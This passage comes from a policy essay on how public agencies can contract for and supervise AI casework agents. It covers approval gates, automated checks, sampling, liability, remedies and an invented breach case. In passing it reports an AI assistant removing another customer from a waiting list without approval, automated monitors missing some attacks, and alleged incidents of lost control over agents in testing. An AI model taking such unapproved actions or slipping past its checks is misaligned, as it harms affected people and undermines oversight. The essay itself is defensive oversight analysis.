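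The agency also has to limit how many requests one person handles. Anthropic's testers had almost stopped catching anything by their 50th request, and with about 218 gated actions a day, two full-time approvers would each pass that number before lunch. For the same total cost, five caseworkers could each handle about 45 a day in a little over two hours and spend the rest of their time on other work.

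The agency could test whether the gate works by adding 50 deliberately wrong proposals to the queue each month, with software ensuring that approving them has no effect, as in Anthropic's study. Reviewing them takes two and a half hours. If caseworkers catch fewer than 40, the agency should change the screen or the workload before it continues to rely on the gate. The specification should include this function because the integrator has to build it.

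Finally, only the agency should be able to switch off the approval gate. From August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans and said it intended to do the same for business customers. Administrators who wanted to keep the old setting had to select it. If an integrator's product follows the developer's default, an ordinary update might remove a government's approval gate. The contract should specify the setting and treat any change to it as material.

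### When there are not enough people

Even 240 hours a month may be more than an agency can spare. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. According to Will, Rojas wanted agents to do the work and then report back. His conditions included minimal privileges for the agent, a thorough risk framework and continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people involved and said that whoever hands over power stays responsible for the consequences.

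Rojas is right about requiring approval for every action, but his argument is weaker for the 4% of actions that can hurt somebody, because an agency that cannot afford two people to check those actions can buy an agent that is unable to take them. The agency also has three cheaper ways to supervise the other 96%.

Sampling means checking some actions after the fact. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how federal and state teams already do this with human decisions, reviewing a random selection of unemployment benefit decisions every quarter. If caseworkers spent 30 seconds on each of 1% of the casework agent's ungated actions, they would need about ten hours a month. They would normally find one error among some 1,150 actions. If a fault began to affect one action in a hundred, they would find 11 or 12, an increase that would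 be hard to miss. Sampling is therefore good at detecting recurring faults, but it is very unlikely to catch an unusual problem that affects only one claimant.

Making actions reversible protects that claimant better. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case in August in which an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. In the casework contract, the two-hour delay on routine letters gives staff time to withdraw a bad batch, and keeping the old phone number lets them restore it. The acceptance test should check that changes can be undone. For example, the agent could change 300 phone numbers, and the integrator would have to restore them all within an hour. Some harm remains, because the claimant may miss a call before the number is restored.

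Automated checks use software, often a second AI model, to examine each action before it happens, and fatigue does not affect them. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. Cursor, which makes coding software, reports that its own check blocked about 4% of the actions it examined and that about 7% of conversations led to an interruption. A similar check could spare caseworkers many unnecessary questions.

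Most of the evidence for automated checks comes from companies that sell them and from coding, where a dangerous command is often easier to spot than a wrong deadline in a letter. When Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with artificial examples, the check still missed 7% of them after improvements. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The casework agent should therefore have the check in addition to the gate. The contract should state who supplies the check, because a second copy of the same model may well misread a letter the same way.

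### When a limit should loosen

Fixed limits have drawbacks. A claimant whose letter waits a day for approval may need the money that day. An approval gate can also reduce accuracy if the agent is more accurate than the person checking it. In Gosciak and colleagues' study, caseworkers rejected correct answers. Limits also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that an isolated environment needs new configuration for every new capability, and developers release new capabilities constantly.

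In its study of autonomy, Anthropic concludes that it is too early to mandate particular forms of supervision, such as approval of every action. Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because the agents it sells are more valuable when they work alone. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it counts against requiring the same supervision for every action.

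This objection is weaker when only a few classes of action require human approval. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but an agency may not learn that a deadline was wrong until a claimant loses her appeal. Anthropic expects the shift to more autonomy to be slower where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. The benefits of more autonomy also need proof. When Magesh and colleagues tested an AI tool with unemployment benefit staff in Colorado, the staff rated it highly, but their work was no better or faster than that of colleagues who had no AI.

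The best answer to these objections is to loosen the limits as evidence builds up. The six agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gains access and independence gradually and loses them after failures. These phases can be written into the contract's table of action classes. Because the table describes actions, not models, it does not go out of date when the developer releases a new version.

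For example, the agent makes 1,200 changes to postal addresses a month. If it made no errors in three months, or 3,600 changes, the agency could be fairly confident that it would make no more than about one wrong change a month. But the agency cannot rely on counting how often the approvers refused a change. If they catch only 14% of errors, three months without a refusal would be consistent with about seven wrong changes a month. A second caseworker should therefore review the same changes without seeing the first decision, which takes 180 hours and costs $10,800. Removing the approval gate then saves $3,600 a month, which recovers the cost of the review in three months.

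The agency should decide separately for each class whether to remove the gate, and the integrator should have no right to its removal. The gate should return automatically when the model version changes or an incident occurs in that class, and stay until new tests are complete. Bidders can price this if the solicitation states the evidence required for each step.

Three limits should stay fixed however good the agent's record looks: the agent cannot change its own permissions, the agency controls the logs, and the agency can stop the agent. These limits take little staff time, so the agency would gain almost nothing by relaxing them. If it loosened another limit by mistake, it would need all three to notice the mistake and restore the limit.

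## Checking compliance and enforcing the contract

After the agency signs the contract, somebody has to check whether the integrator keeps its promises and act if it does not. In the invented benefits case, the main tests and samples would cost about $132,000 in the first year, or 4.4% of the $3 million contract: $30,000 to mark the acceptance test, $30,000 to check the first month of live work, $20,000 for the four quarterly retests, and $52,000 for weekly samples. The agency should set this money aside before it signs, because checks are easy to cut later.

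### The first year after signature

The buyer has the most leverage just before acceptance, when it has not yet paid. Under the traditional federal terms for commercial purchases, it can still demand repairs after acceptance, but only within a reasonable time after it found the defect or should have found it, so an agency that never reads its logs could lose a claim. This right can also end once the product has changed substantially for a reason other than the defect. An agent may get a new model twice a year, so the contract should state that an update does not cancel claims about the old version.

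The agency's own logs record what the agent did, but the agency needs the right to audit the integrator's records to find out whether the integrator ran its weekly searches, what its engineers knew, and whether it passed the reporting duty on to the developer. The clause should list the records, give the integrator five working days to produce them, and limit the request to this contract to protect other customers' confidential information. The agency should pay for the audit unless it reveals a serious breach.

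Audits should be small enough for the agency to run twice a year. The agency could pick 20 finished cases at random and ask the integrator for the model version, system prompt and approvals behind each. At two hours a case, each audit would cost $2,400. If the integrator had lost the records for one case in ten, the audit would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of those cases.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agent. In American federal practice, only the contracting officer can change or end the contract, and that person may never have seen the agent work. The agency should therefore name a duty official and a deputy in the benefits office, either of whom can cut off the agent's access without prior approval. The contracting officer decides later who was at fault. The contract should also state that the integrator cannot charge for a precautionary stop as a contract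 change.

Finally, the agency should record breaches where other buyers can find them. Federal agencies record contractors' performance in a shared database and can use the ratings when awarding later contracts, so a "satisfactory" rating for a supplier that hid incidents would mislead the next agency.

### Remedies from mild to severe

A service credit is a discount that the buyer receives on the next bill when the supplier misses an agreed level of performance.

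| Remedy | Suitable breach | Credible when | Weak when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | A fault the supplier can repair | The plan has a date, a test and a stated consequence | The agency keeps accepting new plans |
| Withheld payment | Missing records or unfinished work | The agency pays after each month's work | It paid for the year in advance, or pays $1 |
| Service credit | Small failures that both sides can count | The credit costs more than the repair | The supplier has priced the credits into its bid |
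| Suspension | A fault that could still harm somebody | Staff can take over the work | Nobody else can do it |
| Termination | A serious or repeated breach | A replacement is ready | The supplier holds the only usable case history |
| Exclusion from future contracts | Dishonesty, or serious failure on several contracts | Formal records support it | Only one or two firms can do the work |

The size of a credit matters more than whether the contract includes one. If a repair costs the integrator $80,000 and the credit for leaving the fault alone is $5,000 a month, an integrator with a year left on the contract would save money by paying $60,000 in credits instead of making the repair. A credit that rises each month would solve this. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that only punishes, so the agency should record how it estimated the harm from each kind of breach.

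If an agency suspends the whole agent, its staff must handle 900 cases a day by hand. At 20 minutes a case, that takes 300 hours, or 40 caseworkers. At $60 an hour, it costs $18,000 a day, while the agency would save only about $11,400 a day in fees. Stopping one function is much more realistic. For example, if the agent stopped writing letters with appeal deadlines, six people could write the roughly 136 needed each day by hand.

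The federal government can also end a contract for convenience, without proving fault, and pay for the work done so far. An official who wants to avoid a two-year argument over blame may sensibly prefer this, but it leaves no finding against the supplier that later buyers could rely on to exclude it. Under the EU's procurement directive, for example, a buyer may exclude a firm for up to three years if serious failings on an earlier public contract led to early termination, damages or a comparable sanction.

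The two Anthropic rulings leave the legal limits on excluding suppliers unsettled. A benefits agency can stay well within those limits if it bases any exclusion on breaches that it has recorded and that the supplier has had a chance to answer.

### Dependence on one supplier and the cost of leaving

The threat of termination is effective only if the buyer can manage without the supplier. The Pentagon's departure from Claude is the best-documented test so far. The order of 27 February 2026 allowed six months for the change. On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *El Pentágono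 deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) noted that this was more than a month past the deadline.

Even one of the world's richest buyers, with several rival developers eager to help, took about seven months to switch. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute, since any model might fall behind. He also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had a strong incentive to praise the switch, but if he is right, much of the disruption came from the move itself rather than from a worse product.

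The benefits agency can buy several kinds of protection. The prices here are invented.

| Protection | Extra cost | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly export drill | $15,000 | Case history that nobody else can read | The agency still has no other agent |
| Second model, tested in the same scaffold | $80,000 in the first year | Loss or decline of the developer's model | Failure of the integrator |
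| Second integrator handling 10% of cases | $300,000 a year | Failure of the first integrator | A fault in the model, if both use the same one |
| Three months of overlap at the end | $750,000 once | A gap in service during the move | Any failure before then |

In the drill, the integrator exports 100 case histories and another firm tries to load them. The export should include the agent's notes on each claimant, the log of its actions and the instructions it worked under. The drill costs little and tests a promise that might otherwise go untested until the two sides are in dispute. Bristows also advises settling what the supplier may keep after termination and for what purpose.

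The second integrator costs as much as handling every case by hand for 17 days. That is hard for a single agency to justify unless it expects long outages or gets a much better price by having a competitor available. A tested second model is probably the best value, though it also needs retesting, because a standby that nobody has run for a year may fail when the agency needs it.

Agencies also need to settle who owns the results before they award the contract. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a tool that assessed disaster damage from aerial images. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), they could not share its results with state partners because they had not obtained the necessary data rights when they signed the contract.

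Sometimes a supplier stops offering a service, or the government removes the supplier. OpenAI's (2026) terms for sales through the reseller Carahsoft, marked as approved by GSA on 30 April, promise a pro rata refund if OpenAI discontinues a service. If the integrator had prepaid $400,000 for a year of model access and lost it after nine months, it would get $100,000 back but nothing towards testing a replacement. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026) reported that GSA took Anthropic's products off the Multiple Award Schedule in March. An agency whose agent ran on an Anthropic model could therefore have had to replace the model even if it had no complaint about the agent.

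### Liability for an action the agent had permission to take

In the earlier example, the agent changed a claimant's address because she was visiting her sister. Suppose she misses a payment notice and her rent payment bounces.

The claimant will seek a remedy from the agency, which has duties to her under benefits law whatever software it uses. General law supports this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 comparison of liability rules in the EU, the United States and India, treats a European organisation that deploys an agent as bound by what the agent does within its configured scope. American courts would reason by analogy with human agents, and the outcome would depend on the facts. The EU's new product liability directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers only injury, damaged property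 and lost data, not a missed benefit payment.

The contract determines whether the agency can recover its costs from the integrator. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), suppliers usually start by offering terms that provide the service "as is", limit their indemnities (promises to cover claims by outsiders) mostly to intellectual property, exclude indirect losses, and cap their other liability at the fees the customer paid. The firm thinks customers who pay substantial fees can often negotiate better terms, but buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to.

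An agency can best protect itself by writing down its intent. Mayer Brown (2026) advises starting an integrator's scope of work with the business process, including which decisions the agent may make and where a person must still review them. For addresses, one sentence would be enough, such as "The agent may propose a new postal address only if the claimant has written that she has moved permanently." A change based on a two-week visit would then breach the contract, even though the software permitted it.

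*Delegation Rights* (2026) starts from much the same idea as Markham, that responsibility should follow control, and applies it to agents. The provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authorised scope, missing logs and misleading claims of compliance, and the account holder would be responsible for knowingly overriding a required warning. The paper does not derive this division from its economic model, but the result is sensible here, since the integrator would be liable if the agent misread the letter.

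Terms are stricter further up the supply chain. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account", and OpenAI's Carahsoft terms do much the same. Anthropic's archived user terms mention agents directly: "You are responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions." *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and finds that they consistently make the user responsible for correctness and legal compliance. They treat an agent's actions as the customer's own use, however little the customer was involved. OpenAI's indemnity for business customers also lapses if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. Many of these documents are standard public terms, and a large customer may well get better ones.

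Suppose a model fault sends wrong deadlines to 300 claimants and each case costs the agency $3,000, or $900,000 in total. The integrator pays the developer $400,000 a year. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* summarises Anthropic's commercial terms as capping liability at the last 12 months' fees and excluding indirect losses. On terms like these, the integrator could recover at most $400,000, and perhaps nothing, so it would have to absorb at least $500,000. If the agency had bought through a reseller with a 3% margin, the reseller would have earned only $90,000 on the whole deal and would be unlikely to be able to pay a $900,000 claim.

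Developers can reasonably defend these terms. They cannot foresee every risk that arises only when someone combines their model with particular tools and records, a point *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes about European law. A developer that charges $400,000 for access would have to charge far more if it also insured every benefits decision in the country. The defence is weaker for a company that also sells the finished agent. Hunton's *"Rogue" AI Agents* argues that a vendor should not market agents as ready for business while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for their unauthorised actions.

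Since the developer's terms may be fixed, the agency should focus on its terms with the integrator. It could cap the integrator's liability at $3 million, the value of one year of the contract, remove the cap for incidents the integrator conceals, and require at least $1 million of insurance. Bidders will raise their prices in return, and a cap that a small firm could never pay is not worth the extra money. The agency should therefore ask to see the insurance policy and check that it does not exclude losses caused by AI.

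### A breach from the first log entry to the remedy

In this invented example, only the agency may switch off an approval gate under the contract, but an update by the integrator switches one off.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March | The update leaves changes of postal address to an automated check, with no caseworker |
| Wednesday 3 March, 9.04 a.m. | The log records the first address change without an approver |
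| Thursday 4 March, 3 p.m. | An engineer at the integrator notices the setting and opens a repair ticket, but nobody tells the agency |
| Monday 8 March, 8 a.m. | The agency's weekly comparison finds 164 unapproved changes |
| Monday 8 March, 8.20 a.m. | The duty official withdraws the agent's permission to edit contact details, then telephones the integrator |
| Wednesday 10 March | The agency uses its audit right to ask for change records and repair tickets |
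| Friday 12 March | The integrator submits a correction plan |
| Wednesday 17 March | The records arrive, including the engineer's ticket |
| Thursday 25 March | The agent passes a retest on 800 letters, 300 of them about addresses |
| Friday 26 March | The agency restores the permission and settles the account |

Caseworkers found that nine of the 164 changes were wrong. The agent could still do harm on the Thursday afternoon, so the integrator owed a report by 7 p.m. that day. A phone call then would have prevented Friday's 55 changes, a third of the total. A daily comparison would have prevented even more at almost no extra cost, because a program does the comparing.

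The breach costs the agency about $22,500. Editing contact details by hand for 14 working days costs $10,300 in staff time, and the retest costs $8,000. Reviewing the 164 changes and contacting nine claimants costs $2,200, and the agency pays two of them a total of $2,000 in compensation.

The agency withholds $150,000 from the $250,000 March invoice while the integrator carries out its plan. After the retest, it keeps $22,500 for its costs and the $50,000 that the contract sets for a concealed incident, and releases $77,500. The integrator objects that its engineer took the setting for a minor bug and concealed nothing. The agency wins because the clause covers any incident that appears in the supplier's own records but was not reported to the agency by the deadline. It might well lose if the clause required proof of intent.

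Nobody seriously considers termination, since three months of overlap with a new supplier would cost $750,000. Instead, the agency records the breach in the performance database and warns that it can end the contract if there is a second breach within a year. The integrator cannot pass its loss to the developer, because the integrator chose the setting and the account was its own.

### What audits show about agencies' capacity

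The example assumes an agency that reads its logs, knows which records to request and can mark 800 letters in a fortnight. GAO's report (GAO-26-107859) suggests that many agencies would struggle to do this. Its auditors studied 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved, as well as officials at the Department of Commerce. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, so the findings can show how purchases go wrong but not how often.

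Officials at all five agencies told GAO that they had too little access to technical experts such as data scientists and software engineers. All five also had difficulty defining requirements and deciding how to test AI before and after the contract award. The system in the sample most similar to the casework agent is Automated Decision Support, which helps Veterans Affairs assess benefit claims. Officials working on it had trouble even setting the criteria for choosing a supplier.

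Buying quickly made it harder for some agencies to enforce what they needed from vendors. Maven, the military programme that analyses images to find possible targets, began without well-defined requirements because speed was the priority, and officials then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. FEMA bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract to meet a deadline, and could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

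None of the four purchasing agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs retired a tool for detecting suicide risk because it was not enough of an improvement to justify its cost. The department wrote down no lessons, although it had several similar projects. FEMA staff noticed that the damage-assessment tool confused different types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record, so an official elsewhere in FEMA would have had to discover the fault again. FEMA later extended the work for a year.

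GAO recommended that the four agencies require their staff to collect such lessons and share them through a GSA repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. GAO also found better practice at Maven, where managers now give small contracts to several vendors before committing to a large one, and add performance measures to follow-on contracts. Even an agency without many engineers can adopt these practices.

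Inspectors general, who audit individual departments from within, found related problems in 2026. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm cites a June report on Veterans Affairs, whose leaders had not classed its chat tool as high-impact because they compared it to a search engine. The inspector general called the comparison flawed. A May report on the Department of Agriculture found inadequate controls over approved AI uses and a greater risk that staff would use unapproved tools. Timm represents contractors in disputes with the government and is arguing a case, but the findings he cites come from the inspectors.

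### Signs that a clause exists only on paper

The casework agent should produce about five reportable incidents a month. If incidents occur independently, the chance of a month with none is below 1%, so a year without reports almost certainly means that the integrator is not looking for incidents or not reporting them. Public disclosures are no substitute for these reports. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the California attorney general's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet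 tested these allegations. If the second is right, a supplier acting in good faith can send no reports because it does not know that incidents have occurred.

An audit right that nobody has used is another bad sign. When an agency first requests an audit, it often finds that the integrator cannot locate the records, or that the integrator's agreement with the developer never included the promised duties. An agency that makes this request in the second month can find these problems before 200 wrong letters go out. A stop control that the duty official has never tried is also a bad sign, as are service credits that the agency has earned but never deducted.

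Waivers are harder to judge, because some are sensible. An agency might let an urgent security fix go live before a retest. Waivers become a problem when officials grant them every time and nobody does the test afterwards. A waiver should name the official who granted it, give a reason and expire after 30 days, so that somebody has to decide again. Labels can have the same effect as waivers, because an agency that doesn't label an AI use high-impact avoids the tests and monitoring that the label requires. Timm counted more than 50 AI uses in civilian agencies' inventories that involved procurement or administrative work, and only one was labelled high-impact. Some of the others may be labelled correctly.
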